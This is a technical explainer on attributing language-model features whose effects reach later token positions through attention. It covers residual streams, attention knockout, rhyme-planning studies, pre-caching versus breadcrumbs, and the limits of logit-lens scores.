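# Attributing features whose effects arrive at later token positions through attention

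## Features, token positions and the routes between them

Feature attribution estimates how much one internal component of a language model, called a feature, contributes to the model's output. Features are directions in the model's internal activations that are active on some pieces of text and not on others. Many match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. A feature can be active at one word, leave the prediction at that word unchanged, and still change predictions a sentence or a page later, because the model's attention layers copy content forward. The obvious score measures only how a feature changes the prediction at the word where it is active, so it is near zero for such a feature even when the feature matters. A score that covers later words but leaves out part of what attention does can fail in the same way.

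### Predictions, positions and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict the next token. At each position $t$, it outputs a probability distribution over the token at position $t+1$, given tokens 1 to $t$. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore yields a thousand predictions, so "the effect of a feature on the output" is ambiguous unless we specify which predictions we mean.

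Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each position and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running vector the name residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads, and an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small feedforward network). Both parts add their output to the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

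$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line contains positions 1 to $t$, so a head at position $t$ can read the streams of earlier positions as well as its own. The second line contains only position $t$, because an MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at position $t$ into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and then the logits into probabilities.

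No attention head reads from a later position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) enforces this in the part of the model that generates text by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) points out that adding a token to the end of a sequence therefore leaves the representations of all earlier tokens unchanged.

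Since each part of a layer only adds to the stream, what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues give the stream's width as hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single head often works with 64 or 128. One component can therefore read a feature that another does not. In particular, a head at a later position may read a direction that the final readout at the feature's own position does not.

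### One attention head

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a head. The head has four learned matrices. Three of them produce a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives an attention score. A softmax over all positions $j \le i$ turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

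$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back into the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Queries and keys thus determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable computations, which they call the QK circuit (queries and keys) and the OV circuit (through $W_V$ and $W_O$). They imagine running a model twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and using them as constants on the second. In the attention-only models they studied, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

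Suppose a feature adds a vector to the stream at source position $j$. This can change the term $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ in two ways. Along the value path, the change in $x_j$ changes what the head carries to position $i$. Along the routing path, the key $k_j$ may also change, which changes the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and, through the softmax, the weights on every other position that $i$ can attend to. Frozen attention treats the attention weights as constants, so it keeps the value path and drops the routing path.

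*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of both at one token. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Features for the name, active at the first "Sally", travel to the end of the prompt by the value path. Another feature at that token marks the name of an aunt or uncle and helps direct the relevant heads' attention to the token.

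### How researchers find features

Single neurons make poor units of analysis, because many of them activate on several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It encodes an activation vector $x$ as a long list of feature activations and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

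The encoder vector $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ determine how strongly feature $i$ is active, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction the feature contributes. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations that pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Because up to 35% of the variance is unexplained, any account of the model's behaviour in terms of these features is incomplete, whatever attribution method is used.

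A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe steps in a computation, whereas SAE features describe the contents of an activation vector. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The two are interchangeable here because both compute a feature's activation from the vector at a single position, so "feature $i$ is active at source position $s$" means $f_i(x_s) > 0$.

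### Attribution and ablation

To ablate a feature at position $s$, one sets $f_i(x_s)$ to zero, which removes its contribution from the stream, and runs the rest of the model again. The change in a chosen output $y$ is the ablation effect. Attribution estimates that change without the rerun:

$$\text{attribution} = f_i(x_s)\,\left(\nabla_{x_s} y \cdot d_i\right)$$

A feature's attribution is its activation times the gradient of the output $y$ along the feature's direction. It approximates the effect of removing the feature by assuming that the slope of $y$ at the current activation holds all the way down to zero. This assumption can fail. Suppose $y$ equals the activation up to a ceiling of 2, and the activation is 5. The slope at 5 is zero, so the attribution is also zero, but removing the feature lowers $y$ by 2.

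People use attribution instead of ablation because ablation needs a separate forward pass for every active feature at every position. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8. In one of their prompts, the model has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and $y$ is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with only three of the ten most strongly active features. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest ablation effects but ranked 70th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it still shows that activation strength is a poor guide to effect.

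The same example shows that neither definition requires $y$ to be an output at the source position. The Kobe Bryant feature is active in the middle of the prompt, and the output comes at the end. Its score is large because the experimenters picked an output that the feature could affect through attention. If they had scored it only on the prediction made at Bryant's name, they would have measured its effect on that prediction instead.

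Ablation gives the exact effect of one intervention on the recorded outputs, but the rest of the model may compensate for the missing feature. Kamath and colleagues suspect that attention heads do this. When they suppressed attention in some heads and froze the attention of the others, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect as without freezing. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that another part of the model took over what the feature was doing.

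### What can reach a later position

When a model processes a fixed text, such as an existing document, a feature at position $s$ can affect a later position $t$ only through attention, because MLPs act on each position separately. The effect must pass through the keys and values at $s$ in the layers above the feature, since later positions receive nothing else from $s$. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) rely on this fact in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* for myopic training, a method that blocks the gradients from the loss at one position to the activations at another. They need only stop gradients at the keys and values of other tokens. Later predictions can still influence how the model represents earlier tokens, because the model uses the same parameters at every position.

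Position $s$ never reads from a later position $t$, so no head can bring back what another has copied from $s$ to $t$. A feature's effect at its own position therefore comes entirely from computation at $s$: the residual stream, the MLPs, and the heads there, whose queries the feature may change. Its effect at later positions comes entirely from what heads at those positions read from $s$. These heads and the final readout at $s$ can use different directions in the stream, so a feature's having zero effect at its own position does not limit its effect at later ones.

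A model's depth limits how many steps information can take from one token position to another. Each step uses an attention layer, and He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can travel at most as many steps in one forward pass as the model has layers. One step can span any distance within the context. If the text is fixed, a feature after the last attention layer, such as a transcoder feature in the final MLP, can affect only the prediction at its own position.

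In free generation, a feature has a second route to later positions, through the tokens the model samples. The model samples a token from its prediction at $s$ and takes it as input at $s+1$. If a feature changes that token, everything after it may change too, even if no attention head reads from $s$ again. He and colleagues study this loop in chains of thought, the intermediate text that reasoning models write before an answer. A feature without an own-position effect cannot use this route at $s$, but it can do so later if attention carries its content to another position and changes the token sampled there.

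Experiments on fixed text isolate the attention route, while in freely generated text a feature can also act through the tokens the model generates. Rofin and colleagues run both kinds of experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They ablate SAE features and compare the model's predictions at each position of a fixed text, and they separately add feature directions while the model generates text. A change in the generated text shows that a feature influences what follows, but not by which route.

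### Three meanings of "inactive"

People call features inactive in three different situations. The simplest is the dead feature, which never or almost never fires. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. They expected better training to reduce these numbers, so the number of dead features reflects the dictionary more than the language model. Because a dead feature's activation is zero throughout the sample, attribution and ablation both return zero at every position, and adding up effects over later positions cannot change that. A very rare feature may still fire on text outside the sample.

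An apparently inactive feature is one that fires but scores near zero on a chosen measure of effect. The score may be near zero because the effect is measured at the wrong token position or on the wrong output, because the measure leaves out the routing path, or because the gradient happens to be flat. For example, the California feature that helps produce "Sacramento" has a low ablation effect when the question is about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team and the answer is "Boston". That result is correct for "Boston" but doesn't show how the feature affects other outputs.

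The remaining possibility is a feature that fires but affects no output at any position on any text. Such features may well exist. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear out parts of the residual stream that earlier layers have filled, and a feature erased before anything else uses it would not affect the predictions. But showing that a feature has no effect anywhere is much harder than finding a near-zero score. One clear effect at a later position would disprove it, and a zero at the source position is very weak evidence for it, because that measurement covers none of the outputs the feature could reach through attention.

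## Evidence that models prepare information for later tokens

To test whether later predictions depend on information that attention fetches from earlier tokens, researchers block attention between two chosen positions. They have run many versions of this experiment, and blocking attention usually makes the later predictions worse. But this result doesn't show why the information was at the earlier position. The model may have computed it for use at later tokens, or it may have needed it at the earlier token anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change how they train the model.

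### Blocking attention between positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Their prompts name a subject and a relation and stop just before the answer, as in "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$ in a layer, they masked that pair in every head with the same mask that normally hides later positions. They blocked attention from the last position of the prompt over nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and five in GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it normally answers correctly.

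Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% (for example, from 0.5 to 0.2). Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive the relation first and then use it to retrieve the answer from the subject.

Geva and colleagues also projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the other positions they checked. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark", as well as "2" and "3", the numbers of the film's sequels. The numbers might well help predict the token right after "Iron Man", but "Stark" would help little with that. The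 same vector therefore seems to hold content for both the next token and much later ones.

In GPT-2, this content comes mainly from early MLPs. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, the early attention layers at the subject's last token contribute more than the MLPs. The last position's dependence on the subject looks more general. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) repeats the experiment on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models rather than transformers, and reports the same kind of drop when the final token cannot receive information from the subject in late-intermediate layers.

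Sometimes only a few layers matter for passing information to later tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies trigger tokens that make a model switch languages. The researchers zeroed the trigger tokens' stored keys and values, one layer at a time and then cumulatively, and identified layers 0 and 17 as critical. Once the last position has read the trigger, its residual stream holds the information, so that position no longer needs to attend to the trigger.

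A knockout might worsen a model's output even if the blocked link carried no useful information, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other positions and the head receives an unusual mixture of values. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by cutting the link from an identity term to an associated item earlier in the prompt, then making the same cut for an identity that the item is not associated with. If the heads bind the item to its own identity, only the first cut should reduce the model's preference. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) applies the same logic to whole layers, comparing the link of interest with other kinds of links in the same layers. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that the size of the effect also depends on the prompt and on which layers are blocked.

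A small drop is also hard to interpret, because even when the last position cannot attend to the subject directly, it may still attend to a position in between that has already copied the relevant content.

The main limitation for feature attribution, though, is that a knockout blocks a whole position, so every feature active at "Music" loses its route to the last token at once. The experiment shows that at least some of the information at that position matters later, but not how much any individual feature contributes.

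### Why attention weights are not enough

Many early studies read off which tokens a head attends to, which is much easier than intervening, but whether attention weights show which tokens matter to a prediction became disputed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention distributions very different from the learned ones could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found only a weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance. Removing the tokens with high weights often changed little, and removing some with low weights caused severe failures.

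Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. Kadem and Zheng describe the reply as separating two properties that people had conflated: whether an explanation is plausible to a human reader, and whether it is faithful to what the model does. An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are fine for generating hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires intervention.

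In the formula for a head's output, the attention weight is only one factor in what the head carries from one position to another. If the value matrix maps a feature's direction to almost nothing, the head carries almost none of that feature, even with a weight of 0.99. Even if the feature's content arrives, later layers may not use it. The weight is also the same for every feature active at position $j$, so an attention map cannot show which of them matter later.

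Removing heads one at a time can understate the importance of redundant heads. Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, and only removing both shows that the job matters. A feature whose content travels through several heads can therefore look unimportant in every test that removes only one head.

### A rhyme prepared at a line break

The best-known traced case of a feature with a delayed effect comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ends the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token after the first line, before the model had written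 any of the second. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment in detail and then tests it on smaller models.

They then suppressed these features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed words in the middle of the line to ones that led up to "habit", so these features affect several later predictions, not just the last.

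This is much closer to evidence about single features than a knockout is. But the position sweep measured the effect on the final word and not on the word right after the newline, so it shows a later-position effect without showing that the own-position effect is near zero. The 70% figure comes from lines that the model wrote freely, so it doesn't isolate the attention route. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

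Other models mostly don't use the newline this way. Ma and Rui (2026) tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. They then used activation patching, replacing the vector at one position and layer with the vector from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme.

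In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 switched the rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline did almost nothing at any layer, whereas patching the last word of the first line worked at every layer. In these two models, attention carries the rhyme forward from the rhyme word itself, and later computation barely uses the information about the rhyme in the newline vectors. A probe that can decode a future word from a vector is therefore weak evidence that anything in that vector affects later positions.

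Ma and Rui also traced the route in Gemma-3-27B and found that high attention weights did not guarantee a large effect. Three heads attend from the newline to the rhyme word with weights between 0.95 and 0.99, but replacing the outputs of all three at once had almost no effect. Replacing the outputs of the next two heads in the ranking as well raised the rate of switched rhymes to 46%. When Ma and Rui isolated the path from the rhyme word through these five heads to the newline and on to the output, the rate was 57%, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing the entire vector.

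Some evidence also comes from individual SAE features. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on newlines, which fits the finding that steering at the newline doesn't change Llama's rhymes.

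According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), larger models do little planning for the rhyme when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy features such as "rhymes with -ayed". The original rhyme feature therefore affects the final word only after these line-end features appear, most of a line later. A score that covered only the next few tokens could miss this effect.

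In his own tests on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin found no sign of a rhyme planned at the newline. Adding a rhyme-word feature there had a large effect at that position, making the injected word the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but it had no visible effect on the rhyme. His selection method probably contributes to this result, because he looked for features whose decoder vectors point towards particular words, which favours features that promote a word immediately. Jacopin acknowledges that such a search would miss a plan stored in other features.

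Another test avoids the problem by not using features. Jacopin replaced the newline's entire residual stream, at every layer, with that of a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. These small models don't seem to store a usable rhyme at the newline. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, not as a refutation of it.

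### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two hypotheses for why a model computes features at one position that are useful at later ones. Under pre-caching, the model learns to compute these features because they will help later, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need, so the model computes them without any training pressure to help those positions.

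The two differ in where the training signal comes from. Suppose each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's parameters, and let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss on the prediction at position $j$. Since the copies are in fact identical, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train each position to make its own prediction, while the terms with $j > i$ train position $i$ to be useful to later positions, which encourages pre-caching. Myopic training removes the $j > i$ terms. A myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens and use information from them, but it isn't trained to compute information at those positions for later use. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in loss over ordinary training the myopia gap.

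They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit. It usually has to output $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous positions. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the output there, but it means that later positions don't have to compute ten sines at once.

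Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute sines in advance for later positions. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer, and the sum after the second. At $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. At $p = 0.01$, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model still reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. So a feature can be learned because it helps at later positions, yet have no effect there in most of the texts where it is active.

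On real text the picture was different. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in four ways:

| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Next-token training on top of a frozen ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions gives an improvement of 2.05, and the myopic model achieves about 94% of that without any pre-caching. It does slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and worse after that.

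A small gap could also occur with a lot of pre-caching, if it greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy at the current position and improved later predictions by slightly more. The third model in the table tests for this. It reads the past states of a frozen ordinary model, so it can use all of its own computation to predict the next token, and it improves by only 0.02. Pre-caching therefore appears to reduce the ordinary model's accuracy at the current position very little.

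Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. They also trained Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching matters more as models grow. This evidence is weaker because the Pythia runs started from checkpoints produced by ordinary training, so a larger model may have had more pre-caching to unlearn. All the training sequences were 64 tokens long, so the runs also couldn't detect benefits that arrive more than 64 tokens later.

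Which hypothesis is true matters for attribution. A breadcrumb feature helps with the prediction at its own position, so a score measured there should detect it, even if the score underestimates its effect, but a purely pre-cached feature can score zero. The myopia gap gives a rough sense of how much the model's loss depends on pre-cached features. It doesn't identify them, though, and a few of them could still matter a great deal on particular kinds of text even if the average gap is small.

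### Training signals behind individual features

Rofin and colleagues apply a similar idea to one feature at a time. They split the training gradient into three parts, based on whether it passes through the residual stream vector at position $i$ and layer $k$ and which prediction it comes from. Of the gradient that passes through this vector, the *direct* part comes from the prediction at position $i$ and the *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions. The *shared* part doesn't pass through the vector, but it still affects position $i$ because all positions use the same weights. For example, if a feature is useful at position 40, training on position 40 can make it appear at position 12 as well.

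Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with the gradient blocked at the chosen vector. Then

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla (L_i - L_i^{\text{sg}})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j > i} \nabla (L_j - L_j^{\text{sg}})}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

To apply this to a feature, they train a model and use a linear probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the training run with the same random seed and data order. At every step they measure how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form, and add up the results for each part. A positive total means that this part of the training signal helped to produce the feature.

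They also trained models with parts of the signal missing. Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. They removed sharing by using one set of parameters up to a certain position and another set after it.

Two toy tasks test whether the method behaves as expected. In Majority, the model sees ten random tokens and then has to output the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it has to output the token that most often came right after an "A". Because the first ten tokens are random in both tasks, tracking the most frequent token, or whether the previous token was "A", does not help predict them. Ordinary models still represent these features during the first ten tokens. The representations are weakest when both pre-caching and sharing are removed.

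The Majority task needs only a single attention layer, and the myopic model with shared weights solved it perfectly. Conditioned Majority needs two steps. The first layer marks tokens that follow an "A", and the second layer finds those marks. A mark doesn't help the model predict the output at the position where it is made, so myopic training never rewards making it. Myopic models reached 76% accuracy on the first output token, compared with 99% for the ordinary model.

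Rofin and colleagues then turned to OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes can recover the state of the board from its activations, including squares that make no difference to which moves are legal next. They estimated 95% intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to the features for both kinds of square:

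| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero and the pre-cached one is positive, as the theory predicts. But the shared contribution is probably larger than the pre-cached one. A feature with no effect at its own position may therefore exist because later positions use it, or only because the weights that compute it are useful elsewhere. In the second case, it may have no effect on later positions in that text either. Knowing how a feature arose isn't enough to tell whether it affects later positions in a given text, so one has to measure the effect. The experiment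 is fairly small, with one training run, 16 central squares and every fourth position, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares and positions as noisy.

For natural language, they trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Myopic models ended with a loss of 3.29 and ordinary ones with 2.53. Yet probes for 20 syntactic features, such as parts of speech and grammatical dependencies, did about equally well on both. The one clear exception among the features they studied was a token's position in the original story, which the model has to infer because it sees only a 64-token excerpt. In the second and third layers, the pre-cached contribution to this feature was larger than the direct one. Pre-caching therefore lowers the loss substantially with little effect on syntactic features, and most of the features responsible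 for the gap probably weren't probed.

The gap of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in a much bigger model, which is odd if pre-caching grows with scale. The two experiments used different data and training lengths, so we shouldn't expect the gaps to match. They also seem to cut the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues cut it before the key and value matrices, so later predictions can still train these matrices to read earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting it after the keys and values, which would remove that training signal too. Some of their larger gap may therefore come from attention that never learned to read earlier tokens properly, rather than from a lack of pre-cached features.

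Repeating a full training run takes too much compute for a large model, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues rely on their ablations. They divide each feature's effects at later positions by its effect at its own position.

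## How a score can read zero for a feature that matters later

Rofin and colleagues divide a feature's later effects by its effect at its own position, so they have to measure both. Many common scores cover only the prediction at the source position, or a single prediction that the researcher picked in advance, so they can be zero for a feature that affects other predictions. These zeros usually come from the choice of output. Gradients can capture effects that pass through attention, because backpropagation from a logit at a later position runs through the attention layers.

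Suppose a feature with direction $d$ has activation $a$ at source position $s$, and let $y_t$ be an output at position $t$, such as the logit of the correct next token. In these symbols, the attribution formula becomes

$$E_{s \to t} = a\,\left(\nabla_{x_s} y_t \cdot d\right)$$

Each position in the text has one such number. The numbers for positions before $s$ are zero. The number at $t = s$ estimates the own-position effect, and the numbers at later positions estimate the later-position effects. A score that uses only $E_{s \to s}$ stays the same however large the numbers at later positions are.

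### What a head carries forward

Take one attention head in a layer above the feature, and write $W_{OV}$ for the product $W_O W_V$. The residual stream at the source position is the feature's contribution plus everything else, $x_s = a\,d + r_s$. Substituting this into the formula for the head's output at a later position $t$ gives

$$\text{head}_t = A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,(a\,d) + A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,r_s + \sum_{j \ne s} A_{tj}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

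Now hold the attention weights fixed and remove the feature by setting $a$ to zero. Only the first term changes, so the feature's contribution to the head's output at $t$ is

$$\Delta\,\text{head}_t = a\,A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,d$$

Through the value path, the head adds the same vector, $W_{OV}\,d$, to every later position, scaled by how strongly that position attends to $s$. $W_{OV}$ can also map $d$ to a direction that affects the final readout, even if $d$ has no direct effect on it.

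To get the effect on a logit, let $u_t$ be the gradient of that logit with respect to the head's output at $t$. This gradient includes whatever the later layers at $t$ do with the head's output. The value-path effect is then

$$E_{s \to t} = a\,A_{ts}\,g_t, \qquad g_t = u_t \cdot W_{OV}\,d$$

The effect is the activation times the attention weight times a gain $g_t$. Real models also rescale the residual stream before it enters each head, but for this derivation we can treat the scale as a constant and include it in the gain. If several heads carry the feature, their terms add up, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

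An ordinary gradient contains more than this. For $t > s$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{head}_t}{\partial a} = A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,d + \sum_{j \le t} \frac{\partial A_{tj}}{\partial a}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The second term is the routing path, which backpropagation also computes unless the attention weights are frozen. This term can still be misleadingly small when the softmax is saturated. But a score can be zero even when the weights aren't frozen and the softmax isn't saturated.

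### A worked example

In this example, the feature has activation $a = 2$, and the gain on the correct next token's logit is 1.5 at every later position. Four later positions attend to the source position, with weights of 0.05, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The correct token has a probability of 50% with the feature, and the last column of the table shows how far that probability would fall without it if the other logits didn't change.

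| Position | Attention weight on the source | Effect on the logit | Probability without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source position | – | 0 | 50% |
| First later position | 0.05 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Second later position | 0.6 | 1.8 | 14% |
| Third later position | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Fourth later position | 0.05 | 0.15 | 46% |

The weights come from four separate softmaxes, one for each later position, so they don't need to sum to one.

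The zero in the first row requires that the final readout and the MLPs at $s$ not use the direction $d$. The head must also put almost no weight on $s$ when it runs at $s$, since otherwise it would add $W_{OV}\,d$ there too. This last condition is easy to meet, because a head that attends to a particular kind of earlier token need not attend to its own position.

With the attention weights fixed and a constant gain, the output is linear in $a$, so attribution and ablation give exactly the same numbers. Ablating the feature instead of using gradients still gives zero at $s$ and 1.8 at the second later position. A better approximation wouldn't help, because zero is correct for the output at $s$.

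### Scores for the source position

The logit lens is the cheapest way to guess what a feature does, because it requires no text at all. It treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final residual stream and converts it straight into logits. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the version for a feature's decoder vector:

$$\ell(d) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d)$$

Here LN is the model's final normalisation and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The tokens with the highest values in $\ell(d)$ are the feature's top output tokens. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability tools, multiplies the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix in the same way and uses the top tokens to improve its written explanations of features.

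The lens covers only the direct route from the feature to the readout, leaving out every attention head and MLP in between, including those at the source position. For the feature in the example, $\ell(d)$ is close to flat. The lens still returns ten top tokens, because some entries are always the highest, but they mean nothing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* treats the top tokens as a faithful explanation of a feature's role, which would be a mistake here. If we apply the lens to $W_{OV}\,d$ instead, we get the tokens that the feature promotes once the head has moved it.

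*Query Lens* extends the method to indirect effects, which arise when later modules process the feature. It reports coherent sets of tokens for features that were previously uninterpretable.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether the top tokens that the plain logit lens gives for each SAE feature form a coherent group. To pass, a feature's top ten tokens had to be similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and its scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed, so by this test the lens fails to explain about three-quarters of them. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

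Depth also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. An early feature has many layers of attention and MLPs between it and the output, so its direction doesn't need to resemble any output token.

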